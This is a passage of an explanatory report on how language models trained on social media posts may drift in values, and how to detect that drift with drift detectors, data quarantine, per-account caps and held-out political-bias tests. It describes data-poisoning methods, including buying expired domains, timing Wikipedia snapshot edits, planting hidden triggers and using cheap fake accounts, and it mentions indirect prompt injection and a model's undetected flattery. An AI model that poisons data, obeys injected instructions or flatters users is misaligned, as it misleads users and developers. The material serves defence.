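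Models whose pretraining text included tweets from the test period lost about as much performance as the others. So for tasks like these, continual pretraining on new posts may bring little benefit to weigh against the risk of value drift. Hashtag prediction is a clear exception.

Topics also change at different speeds. *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026) found the most drift in politics and conspiracy theories and almost none in food and music. A general detector will therefore tend to flag politics even when nothing unusual is happening.

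### Detectors for language models

Recent methods try to identify what has changed as well as when. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a series of bets. Before each new text arrives, a program chooses a feature that may have become more common, such as a mention of a restaurant's atmosphere. The return rₜ is the new text's score on that feature minus the average score of a reference set of older texts. With a stake of λ, the running total is

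Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ),

and the alarm sounds when it reaches a chosen level, 1/α. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, however the program chooses them. With a large enough reference set, false alarms then come at least 1/α texts apart on average. In tests, 30 reference texts were enough.

In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned atmosphere jumped from 52% to 88%, and the fastest practical detector used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews. In another test, a software update changed the whole structure of AI-written medical notes, and detectors that used embeddings were faster. Questions proposed by a model therefore seem best suited to changes in a few recognisable features, which could include a position on rent caps. However, the changes in these tests were large and sudden.

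A change in who is writing can matter more than the passage of time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models, using a similarity score on which lower numbers mean less similar. Requests from different periods scored 0.54 on average, while requests from different places scored 0.05. The data covered only about a year and came from chatbot requests, not social media posts. If posts behave similarly, though, replacing one group of users with another could change a platform's posts more than a year of news would.

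Such monitoring is feasible at scale. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Setting the alarm level is harder. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies three detectors to a language model's decisions and uses simulation to set the level so that at most 5% of unchanging streams cause a false alarm. A social network's stream is always changing, so this limit is a poor guide to how often people would have to investigate alarms caused by ordinary news.

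### Why a change in posts is weak evidence about values

Suppose a court ruling raises posts about rent caps from 2% to 20% of the stream, and 60% of those posts support caps both before and after the ruling. A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test will very probably raise an alarm, although the balance of opinion on caps hasn't changed. The alarm may still matter to a developer, because the model would train on ten times as many posts about caps, with the same majority in favor, and this could move its answers further toward support for caps.

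Detectors can miss slow changes or flag them late. Suppose support for rent caps among posts rises steadily from 50% to 55% over a year, and a developer classifies 1,000 posts a month and feeds the results to ADWIN. Wherever ADWIN splits the year's posts, average support in the two parts differs by 2.5 points. The threshold is at least 4.8 points, so there is no alarm. With 10,000 posts a month, the alarm would come in about the ninth month, when support is almost 54%. A developer with monthly releases could have trained eight or nine versions by then. A detector that compared each month only with the one before would miss the change, because consecutive months differ by just 0.4 points.

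A fixed reference period makes slow changes easier to detect, but as news accumulates, the stream also becomes less and less like the reference. *CALM* (2025) describes a similar dilemma, in which statistical tests react to harmless noise while performance measures can miss drift that has not yet done damage.

A more basic problem with applying the Drift Detection Method to values is that they have no agreed correct label. Someone has to decide the right answer to "Should the city cap rents?" before an error rate can be calculated. If the company's staff decide, the error rate measures how far the posts are from the staff's opinions. It is better to record which side each post takes, because annotators can agree on that more easily.

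The most serious gap is that the three detectors miss a stream that is lopsided but stable. In the earlier example, a tenth of a platform's users write 69% of its posts. If they do so every month, none of the detectors will raise an alarm, because the stream isn't changing. A model that trains on those posts can still move toward those users' views with every round. This may well be the usual situation, since Pecile and colleagues found that the inequality of engagement on each platform stayed mostly stable over time.

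### Signals closer to the question

Comparing a view's share of the posts on a subject with its share of the accounts that wrote them would reveal a stable imbalance, even in the first month. In the example, the prolific users' view has 69% of the posts but only 10% of the accounts, and the 59-point gap measures how much those users skew the stream. The comparison doesn't cover people who never post.

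A developer can keep news from distorting the totals by calculating the share separately for each subject and combining the results with fixed weights. A surge in posts about rent caps then does not change the combined figure unless opinion within some subject has changed.

Classifying stances by machine introduces its own errors. If a classifier recognises 80% of supportive posts but also marks 20% of opposing posts as supportive, a real rise from 50% to 60% will look like a rise from 50% to 56%. The classifier may also get worse as new names and slogans appear, which could look like a change in opinion. People therefore need to check a fresh sample regularly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) offers a way to reduce this checking by combining a small number of human labels with many machine-made ones.

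Steel and Ruths (2026), in *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models*, point out that tracking one issue finds a shift only if the analyst has picked exactly the right issue and group. They instead map many issues together, for prominent Canadian political figures on several platforms. Tracking more issues separately produces more false alarms. With 100 issues and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each every month, a developer should expect about five false alarms a month.

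Account concentration is how unevenly the posts on a subject are divided among accounts. One measure of it is the effective number of accounts, 1 / Σ qᵢ², where qᵢ is account i's share of the posts. This equals the actual number when every account posts equally often. On the example platform, the effective number for 1,000 users is only about 206. A sudden fall in the effective number on one subject suggests that a few accounts have taken over the discussion, but someone who spreads the same posts across many accounts will not cause such a fall.

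Copied text can expose that tactic. Software can break each post into overlapping sequences of, say, four words, then score two posts by dividing the number of distinct sequences they share by the total number of distinct sequences in the pair. Posts that score above 0.8, for example, are near-duplicates. A burst is a group of near-duplicates that grows much faster than usual, such as 60 in an hour when five is normal. A burst is more suspicious if the accounts are new or have posted the same texts together before.

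Many bursts have innocent causes, since people repeat headlines, song lyrics and the wording of petitions, and retweets are meant to be copies. Organised posters can also evade the comparison of word sequences by having a language model rephrase every post, though embeddings might still show that the posts are unusually alike. Posters will probably try to evade a filter once they know about it. Garcia and colleagues describe research in which writers of fake reviews changed their habits as detection improved.

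### What to do after an alarm

The usual response to drift is to train on the newest data. The Drift Detection Method does this automatically, and Chen and colleagues' system prioritizes posts that the model predicts badly. Khaki and colleagues added the most unusual new samples to the training data of a multi-task language classifier, which then accepted 60% of the inputs it should have rejected, down from 73%.

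The same response could make a chatbot's values worse. A campaign with a new slogan would raise the model's loss and trigger a round of training that gives the campaign's posts extra weight. When an alarm is about political posts, it is better to delay training on them until someone has looked at which accounts and subjects caused it. Testers can also use the alarm to decide which subjects to add when they next question the model.

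A dated record of the incoming posts is useful even without an alert. Suppose tests show that a model's answers on rent caps moved between its May and June versions. If stance shares had moved in the same direction shortly before, the posts are a plausible cause, though the developer would have to retrain the model without them to be sure. If neither the stance shares nor the number of posts on the subject had changed, a new system prompt or different post-training becomes a more likely explanation. A long-standing imbalance in the posts could still be the cause, and the developer could measure its size by comparing stance shares by post with stance shares by account.

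## Holding back, filtering and reweighting posts before training

A developer that postpones training because of an alarm has to store the new posts and later decide which to use. Data quarantine means doing this for every batch, even without an alarm. Researchers and security agencies have proposed most of its steps separately, often for web pages, images or ratings rather than posts. SpaceXAI has not disclosed whether it holds back X posts before training on them.

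Someone might post "Rent caps emptied half the flats on my street" on 3 March. It could be a sincere report, one of 40 posts that a campaigner writes that week, or the work of a paid network. The text alone doesn't show which, so most of the checks depend on the account and on what happens afterwards.

### Capture

On the first day, the developer's software stores each post's text with the account's identifier and creation date, the time, the parent post and the number of likes and reposts. It also stores a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the content and changes if even one character does. Before training, the software recalculates the hash and rejects the post if it doesn't match the stored one.

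Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that anyone can buy an address after its owner lets it lapse, then change the images it serves. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted hashes, which let downloaders detect changed images.

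*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, also recommends hashes. It further recommends keeping a signed log that staff can add to but not secretly alter, and aborting a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

Hash checks can also reject files that have changed in harmless ways. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer that keeps its own copy of each post avoids this loss. But a hash only shows that nobody altered the post after capture, so false posts can pass the check too.

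Records from the first day also preserve evidence that an account's owner may later delete. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) describes accounts that deleted posts to get around Twitter's volume limits, which let them publish more than 26,000 tweets a day. Coordinated networks also repeatedly liked and unliked posts that they later deleted. Looking only at what was still online would have missed both practices.

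### The waiting period

Carlini and colleagues' second attack depends on timing. Developers often train on snapshots of Wikipedia. These start on the 1st and 20th of each month and copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker could change an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot would still contain the change even if an editor reversed it within the hour. The researchers estimated from past edits that an attacker could have got changes into 6.5% of English articles.

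One proposed remedy is to hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%.

X has no editors who reverse a false post, so waiting helps only if new information arrives, such as when the author deletes the post, X suspends the account or journalists expose a campaign. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018), a study of phone-number spam on five social networks, gives some idea of how long suspension takes. About 35% of the suspended accounts were suspended within a day of their first post. The average was 33 days and the longest 158. A month's wait would catch many of these accounts and six months nearly all, but the networks never suspended 68.7% of the spam accounts in the study.

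The speed of enforcement also varies. Pierri et al. (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, found peaks in suspensions around the rounds of the 2022 French election, so fewer accounts may be suspended during the same waiting period in quieter months.

Holding posts back before training does not filter out those of a sincere campaigner, whose 40 posts are still there in April. It also fails against operations that go undetected for longer than the delay, as the Pravda network did.

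### Deleted posts and suspended accounts

When the wait ends, the software looks up the post and its account again and removes the post if either is gone. This can work very well against crude campaigns. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language activity in Japanese-language X, identified 734,173 coordinated accounts and found that X had suspended 96.8% of them. A single check like this doesn't show how soon X suspended them.

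X had also suspended 22% of a sample of Chinese-language accounts that the study did not class as coordinated. X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so a developer that relies on the suspensions without checking them brings X's moderation policy into its training data. If X suspended one political side more readily, the data would lean toward the other. Organised groups could also mass-report opponents to try to get them suspended. Carlini and colleagues foresaw a similar problem on Wikipedia, so they would accept later corrections only from trusted moderators.

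An account's age is a weaker signal than its suspension. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that 65% of the bots it studied joined their first attack when their accounts were more than a year old. People can also buy established accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale at a total of more than $64 million, or about $1,700 each on average, though a few large accounts may make up much of the total.

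### Copies and coordinated groups

The software next compares the post with others from the same weeks, using the near-duplicate and burst checks that also serve as drift alarms. If 60 accounts published nearly the same sentence about empty flats, it keeps one copy. This removes most of the benefit of copying and pasting, and stops retweets from giving one person's opinion extra weight. Removing duplicates misses campaigns that rephrase every post.

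Trusting a claim only if it appears in many places would backfire on a social network, because a few hundred fake accounts repeating the claim look like consensus. Carlini and colleagues and the NSA guidance both suggest this test for web-crawled data, where an attacker would have to control many different websites to pass it.

Anomaly detectors look for posts unlike the rest. They work better when an attacker controls a large part of the data than when the attack is small and stealthy, according to a taxonomy of attacks on AI by the US standards institute NIST (2025).

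### Quality and toxicity filters

A classifier then scores the post for spam, gibberish and abuse. Filtering on these scores reduces the insults a model might learn to imitate, but it misses polite propaganda and false claims in ordinary English. It may also improve safety less than developers hope. In the "Brain Rot" experiment, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose almost as much after training on accurate, thoughtful tweets as after training on sensational ones.

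These filters can wrongly remove posts by marginalized people. Birhane and colleagues, whose work on image datasets Carlini and colleagues quote, warn that careless filters are "likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences". A person who describes being called a slur may well repeat the word, and a classifier trained mostly on standard English may misclassify posts written in a dialect.

Suppose a tenth of the posts are in a dialect, and the filter wrongly rejects 20% of these posts but only 5% of the others. The dialect's share falls from 10% to 8.6%. The overall loss is modest, but it could be much larger on subjects such as racism, where posts would contain the words the filter was built to catch. A developer can measure these wrongful rejections by having speakers of the dialect check a sample of rejected posts.

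### Discounting users by their record

A person's other posts or ratings can help show whether to trust a new one. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* was an early, careful test of this idea. Meta's researchers used 200 labelled examples, about ten per simulated user, to train small classifiers to recognise unsafe messages. Half of the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the standard case.

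The best method splits the examples into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the other parts. It discards every user whose labels differ from the predictions too often, then removes any remaining labels that differ from the predictions. The table shows the final error rates.

| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Trolls who mark subtle unsafe messages as safe |
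|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll examples, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, combining both kinds of removal closed most of the gap between no defence and perfect removal. It caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it discarded were not troll examples. Against trolls who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and called them safe, the combination was worse than no defence.

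The researchers also tried a related method on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Scoring each message together with the same user's other messages identified poor messages better than scoring each one alone.

Newer methods weight raters instead of removing them. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) alternate between estimating which of two answers is better, given each rater's reliability, and estimating each rater's reliability, given which answers were judged better. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters all agree, the comparison gets a weight of 0.88, while a three-to-two split gets 0.51. With DPO, this raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%.

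The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. This is reasonable when one answer is plainly more helpful, but much less so when the answers are about rent caps. In one dataset, the method raised the share of comparisons classed as ties, which training ignores, from 12% to 29%. Ignoring contested comparisons could keep the model from amplifying a narrow majority's view, but a view shared by all the active raters would still get full weight.

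Huang and colleagues also found that the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had rated very little, because the method had too little data on them. Most chatbot users rate very little, so without a correction the method could discount them and give more influence to users who rate often.

One score per person is also crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the score stays the same in every context, although someone may judge plumbing advice well and poetry poorly. A person can exploit this by rating routine answers honestly to build up a record, then voting strategically on politics. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that standard training methods assume truthful ratings and ignore incentives to rate strategically.

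The choice of whom to discount can change what the model learns about values. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from human feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters may have no real opinion on a question, which is a good reason to discount them. But their ratings leaned in a particular direction, so removing them shifted the average as well as reducing the noise.

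### Capping posts per account

None of the steps so far changes much about 40 sincere and differently worded posts by one campaigner. A cap on the number of posts per account does. In the earlier example, the 100 users who hold view A post 20 times each and the other 900 once, which gives A 69% of the posts. With a cap of c posts, for c up to 20, A's share of the training data is

100c / (100c + 900).

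A cap of two reduces A's share to 18%, and a cap of one restores 10%, its share of the users.

The cap works only if each account represents a different person. Suppose someone opens F fake accounts and uses each to post in favour of A as often as the cap allows. To give A a share s of the data, they need

F = (900 / c) × s / (1 − s) − 100.

| Cap per account | A's share without fakes | Fake accounts for a 50% share | Fake accounts to regain 69% |
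|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 80 | 300 |
| 2 | 18% | 350 | 900 |
| 1 | 10% | 800 | 1,900 |

Fake accounts are cheap to verify. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), phone verification for a fake X account costs $0.10 on average, so verifying 800 accounts costs $80 and verifying 1,900 costs $190. Some verifications fail, however. In the study's tests on fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time.

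Reusing phone numbers lowers the cost per account further. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older prices of $0.14 to $0.42 for a SIM card to verify Google accounts. If one card verifies five accounts, that comes to between 3 and 8 cents each. A platform can raise the cost by limiting the number of accounts per phone number.

The cap works better together with the waiting period. Suppose that before the wait ends, X suspends coordinated accounts at the rate in the Chinese-language study, where about 3% were still active. To have 800 accounts left, the attacker would have to buy about 26,000, for $2,600 instead of $80. A government could easily pay that, but running 26,000 accounts that look independent is harder than buying them.

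The number of fake accounts needed to make a minority view look as common as its opposite grows with the number of real people who post on the subject. If 900,000 people opposed view A and 100,000 held it, matching the opposition under a cap of one post per account would take 800,000 fake accounts. Caps therefore protect popular subjects much better than obscure ones. They are also weak against hidden triggers, since 250 documents were enough to plant one in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. At one document per account, verifying 250 accounts would cost $25, although those documents were far longer than a typical post.

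A cap of one also discards 1,900 of the 2,900 posts. To keep them all, a developer can multiply the training loss for each post by 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of posts by that account. Every account then has the same total weight, and A again gets 10%. A weight of 1/√nᵢ is a compromise that gives A 33%.

### Whose opinions the weights represent

Weighting every account equally restores the mix of views among people who post, which may differ from the mix in the country. If 30% of the public hold view A, each capped post in favour of A would have to count 3.9 times as much as one against to match the public. A developer who wants balanced answers might prefer 50%. On a factual question, none of these shares is a good target, because a claim isn't true just because many people believe it.

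Statistics can't determine which target is right, so the weights a developer gives posts reflect its own values. Leaving the posts unweighted does too, since people who post a lot then have more influence. A developer can at least publish the target and the reasons for it, which would let outsiders distinguish an intended change from drift.

Developers who train on user ratings must also decide how much weight to give those ratings relative to safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with three reward models: one predicts whether users of Meta's chatbot will give an answer a "Love" reaction, one predicts experts' judgements of helpfulness, and one penalises harmful answers. The first model sometimes scored proper refusals too low, because users rarely react to a refusal with "Love".

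### A trial update

The developer then tests the remaining posts before they affect any user. NIST describes an early method, RONI, which adds one example to the training data and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls. Doing this for a million posts would take a million training runs, so a developer of a large model would have to test posts in batches.

The developer trains one copy of the current model on the new batch and another on the same amount of older, vetted text, because any further training can change a model. Testers then ask both copies the same questions about values. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the developer can reject the batch, or split it in half and repeat the test on each half. If one of 64 equal parts is responsible, six rounds of halving will find it. If both halves cause a similar shift, the cause is more likely a general slant across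 the posts than a planted cluster.

This is the only step that measures the effect on the model directly, so it can catch a shift toward the views of sincere but loud users as well as an attack. It can miss hidden triggers and shifts on subjects that the questions don't cover. NIST calls attacks that target a small set of inputs "notoriously challenging to defend against". Small shifts can also add up: if the developer accepts shifts of up to 2 percentage points a month, the model could move 24 points in a year, so testers also need to compare each version with a fixed older one.

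If the batch passes, the developer releases the new weights and keeps the old ones, along with a list of the posts used in training. If a fault appears later, investigators can use the list to trace it to the posts that caused it. Rejecting a bad batch is much better than repairing the model afterwards, because further training may not undo all the damage.

### Slow change in the official guidance

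The NSA guidance supports much of this pipeline. It recommends cleaning the data before every training run and validating the system whenever new data or user feedback enters it. But the guidance is mainly about security, and its advice is better suited to stopping attackers than to limiting the influence of very vocal users.

The guidance suggests, for example, that slow change is more likely to be natural drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. But on a social network, a court ruling can change what people post overnight, and an attacker can add just a few accounts a week. A gradual takeover by prolific users would count as natural drift, for which the guidance recommends regular updates with current data, and those updates would train the model on more of these users' posts.

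The guidance also suggests outnumbering a small set of poisoned examples with clean ones. This makes sense for contested opinions but not for hidden triggers, given later results by Souly and colleagues.

NIST calls Microsoft's chatbot Tay the first real-world case of poisoning and says that Microsoft updated Tay in real time from users' interactions. Microsoft's public statements don't establish this, but NIST's warning about systems that keep learning from new inputs is sound. In the cases NIST lists, attackers prepared their examples after a system's release and counted on later updates to include them. Holding posts back before training delays the result of an attack, which makes it harder for attackers to learn what works.

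### Stale knowledge and the retrieval alternative

Quarantine makes a model's knowledge older. Suppose the developer holds posts for 30 days, takes two weeks to train and test, and releases a model every month. The newest post in the training data is then about 44 days old on release day and 74 days old just before the next release. With a six-month hold, the range is roughly 194 to 224 days. The NSA guidance recommends both long reviews and regular updates with current data, but includes no advice on how to balance them.

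The delay from holding posts back may not matter much for many purposes, since Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that newer pretraining text brought little benefit on most of their Twitter tasks. It matters more for new names, slang and events, but the model can look these up in live posts, so a developer could use recent posts only for retrieval.

Retrieval is probably the better default where values are concerned, because the effect of a misleading post is easy to undo. But it has to work within seconds, which rules out a waiting period. The developer can still limit retrieval to one post per account, merge copies and skip suspended accounts.

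A model can also follow instructions in the posts it retrieves. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection when an attacker plants the instructions. Training the model to treat posts as evidence rather than instructions reduces this risk, but the training doesn't have to use live posts.

A developer can combine the two designs by making recent posts available through search and training only on older, capped posts. The developer still has to keep conversations that contain retrieved posts out of the training data. Otherwise, the model could be trained on its own answers that repeat posts that never went through quarantine.

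## Testing the model's values on held-out questions

A trial update reveals a shift in values only if testers ask about the right subjects in the same way each time. A held-out value evaluation is a fixed set of questions about values that the developer keeps out of training and asks every version of the model. Because it tests the model rather than the posts, it can catch drift from any cause, including a steady imbalance in the feed that no drift detector would flag.

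### Building the question set

The developer starts by listing the positions, norms and priorities it wants to track. For a model that takes in posts from X, the list should include subjects people argue about constantly on X and others they rarely mention. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, opinions moved more on questions that the training data covered. If a model's answers shift on immigration but not on school uniforms, recent posts become a more plausible cause. The list should also include norms such as candour, because the release tests for GPT-4o didn't measure flattery and so missed it.

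Each question needs several wordings, some of them reversed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews research suggesting that models answer "yes" less readily than "no". Suppose a model's real support for rent caps is 60%, and this reluctance lowers the share of "yes" answers to any question by 10 points. "Should the city cap rents?" then gets 50% yes. "Would capping rents be a mistake?" gets 30% yes instead of 40%, which implies 70% support. Averaging the two estimates of support, 50% and 70%, gives the correct 60%.

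Asking some questions in the voice of users with opposing views separates the model's default position x from k, its tendency to agree with whoever is asking. If y₊ is the average position of answers to a supporter of rent caps and y₋ the average for an opponent, then

x = (y₊ + y₋) / 2 and k = (y₊ − y₋) / 2.

With averages of 0.5 and −0.1, the default position is 0.2 and k is 0.3.

The set should include open tasks as well as multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score, because few people use a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. For example, the model could draft a speech for a tenants' group and another for a landlords' association. Bernardelle and colleagues cite work by Wright and others in which the same models gave different political results on fixed-choice and open-ended questions.

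### Separating weights from reading

Testers keep everything except the weights constant between versions: the system prompt, the sampling temperature, the scoring rules and the treatment of refusals. A change in how often a model refuses can be mistaken for a change in its values. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered political quiz questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often. If a model gives 60 answers for rent caps and 40 against, and the next version replaces 30 of the 60 with refusals, support among the remaining answers drops from 60% to 43%, even though the model opposes caps no more often than before. Counting refusals as a separate kind of answer avoids this mistake.

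Testers then run each version with search off, and again with search results saved on different dates. The question has to stay the same throughout, unlike in Convovo's search-off test, which also added the candidates' names. The figures below are invented and show the share of answers that favour rent caps.

| | Search off | Posts saved in spring | Posts saved in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring weights | 58% | 60% | 67% |
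| Autumn weights | 62% | 64% | 75% |

A user would have seen support rise from 60% to 75%. New weights alone account for 4 points and new posts alone for 7. The other 4 points appear only when the autumn weights are combined with the autumn posts, so the newer model must also respond more strongly to retrieved text. Deleting the posts would not make the model less susceptible, and a test with search off would miss this change.

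Liu and colleagues found large differences of this kind between trained models. One of their interventions, called "override", acts on a model only while it answers. It flipped 58% of answers in models that had been politically neutral through both stages of training, but only 2% in models that had been Republican through both.

A new version of the model may write different search queries and find posts that aren't in the saved results, so testers also need some runs with live search.

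### The main instruments

OpinionQA, described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, compares a model's answers to multiple-choice questions from a Pew survey panel with the answers Americans gave, so testers can see which groups the model most resembles. GlobalOpinionQA does the same with surveys from many countries. Liu and colleagues based their agreement score on OpinionQA. Their trained models scored from 0.00 to 0.99 for agreement with Democrats, so the questions can detect almost any lean that training produces. But both question sets are public and may already be in a model's training data.

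OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses open questions instead. Its set has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic, from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and charged. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint,
- amplifying the user's political stance,
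- presenting political opinions as the model's own,
- covering one side more fully than another, and
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral prompts produced little bias. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones, so a single value of k would not describe these models well. OpenAI also graded a sample of real traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher.

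OpenAI left web search out of this evaluation. That is a reasonable way to isolate the model's weights, but it means the test can't measure how retrieved posts affect its answers.

Anthropic has reported political bias results for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. Its testers give a model the same task from opposing political sides and compare the responses. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores poorly. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, and two Claude models in 94% and 95%. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reported scores of 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

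The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots in June 2026 and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Gab's Arya in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

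In 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. It asked each question three times in fresh conversations and pressed a chatbot up to five times if it refused to answer. The results for Grok were inconsistent, and other tests make its political leaning even less clear.

| Test | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test, Brookings | Grok, 2025 | Clear move to the right since earlier testing |
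| Pew typology quiz, Brookings | Grok, 2025 | "Establishment liberal" |
| Paired prompts, Anthropic | Grok 4 | Even-handed in 96% of pairs |
| Washington Post, via The Decoder | Grok 4.3 | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers |
| Forced choice of candidate with search, Convovo | Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% of two-party choices |

The Grok results in this table move back and forth across the political spectrum. Some of the differences may come from new versions, but the two Brookings results conflict even though they concern the same chatbot in the same period. The results for Arya also conflict. Brookings found it conservative on almost every question, while the Post found that it made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Because different instruments can give such different results for the same chatbot, establishing drift requires applying the same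 instrument to successive versions.

Brookings attributes Grok's move to the right mainly to fine-tuning. But it tested the public chatbot, and xAI had been rewriting the system prompt during 2025, so it's impossible to tell from the quizzes whether the shift came from the weights or the instructions.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's headline scores can also miss drift because they measure how balanced a model's answers are, but not which way they lean. A model that moved from slightly left of centre to slightly right of it could keep the same score. Developers who want to detect drift need to record which side each answer takes. They also need the unsigned measure D, the average change in answer shares, because a signed average would cancel out equal shifts to the left on some questions and to the right on others.

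### How many answers a test needs

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers favours rent caps, and testers want to detect a change of d between two versions. With n independent answers per version, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). If testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power), they need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

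Detecting a 2-point change near 50% takes about 9,800 answers per version, compared with about 1,570 for a 5-point change and 390 for a 10-point change. Testing 20 subjects separately, while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, would take nearly 19,000 answers per version on each subject to detect a 2-point change.

Repeated answers to one question say little about other questions. If the true shift varies from question to question with a standard deviation of τ, then with Q questions and m answers to each, the standard error of the average shift is

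√[(τ² + 2p(1 − p)/m) / Q].

Suppose a test has 200 questions with 49 answers each, or 9,800 answers in total, and the shift varies across questions with a standard deviation (τ) of 10 points. The standard error is then 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 if every question shifted equally, and the power to detect a 2-point shift across the whole subject falls to about 51%. Unlimited repeats of the same 200 questions would barely raise it to 80%, because a test with few questions can measure the shift on those questions very precisely and still miss the shift across the subject. Doubling the number of questions to about 400, still with 49 answers each, would also restore 80% power.

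### Slow drift and the fixed reference

Suppose a developer updates a model every week, as xAI appeared to promise for Grok 4.20, and each update moves its answers half a percentage point in the same direction. After a year, its answers have moved 26 points, from 50% to 76%. If the developer only blocks releases that differ from the previous version by more than 2 points, the true change is within the limit every week.

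Weekly significance tests on 9,800 answers wouldn't help much. They would raise about six alarms in the year for a drifting model, compared with two or three for a model with no drift. Staff could easily dismiss six alarms as bad luck, particularly if a repeat test raised no alarm.

The developer therefore also has to compare each version with a fixed older version whose answers it has stored. After four weeks, the shift from that older version reaches 2 points, which the test has an 80% chance of detecting. After six weeks, the shift is 3 points and the chance of detecting it is about 99%.

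The reference must not move forward automatically with each release, since that would bring back the original problem. But it will age as issues appear that nobody had thought to ask about. The developer can test the old weights on these new issues too, if it has kept the weights in working order.

### Answers that change with the wording

Critics of political tests for language models argue that the answers are too unstable to reveal underlying values. Röttger and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, and Bernardelle and colleagues list their work among proposals for standard procedures and for testing whether answers stay the same when questions are reworded. Brookings found that at least one of Arya's three answers to a question differed from the others 42.5% of the time.

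Bernardelle and colleagues studied a more systematic kind of instability by having seven open models adopt 200,000 invented personas and take the Political Compass Test, which produced more than 260 million responses. Personas with no political label spread the largest models' results over as much as 49% of the test's map, compared with 14% to 35% for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Adding right-wing authoritarian cues to the personas moved every model in the intended direction.

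This is a strong argument against describing a model's politics with a single point on a chart, but a weaker one against measuring change. If testers give two versions the same mixture of wordings and personas, instability adds noise to both results without favouring either side, and using more wordings reduces the noise. Instability may also be worth tracking, because a model that changes position with every rewording is presumably easier for posts to influence. Brookings used only the most frequent of several answers, and acknowledges that this hides the instability.

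### Questions that leak into the feed

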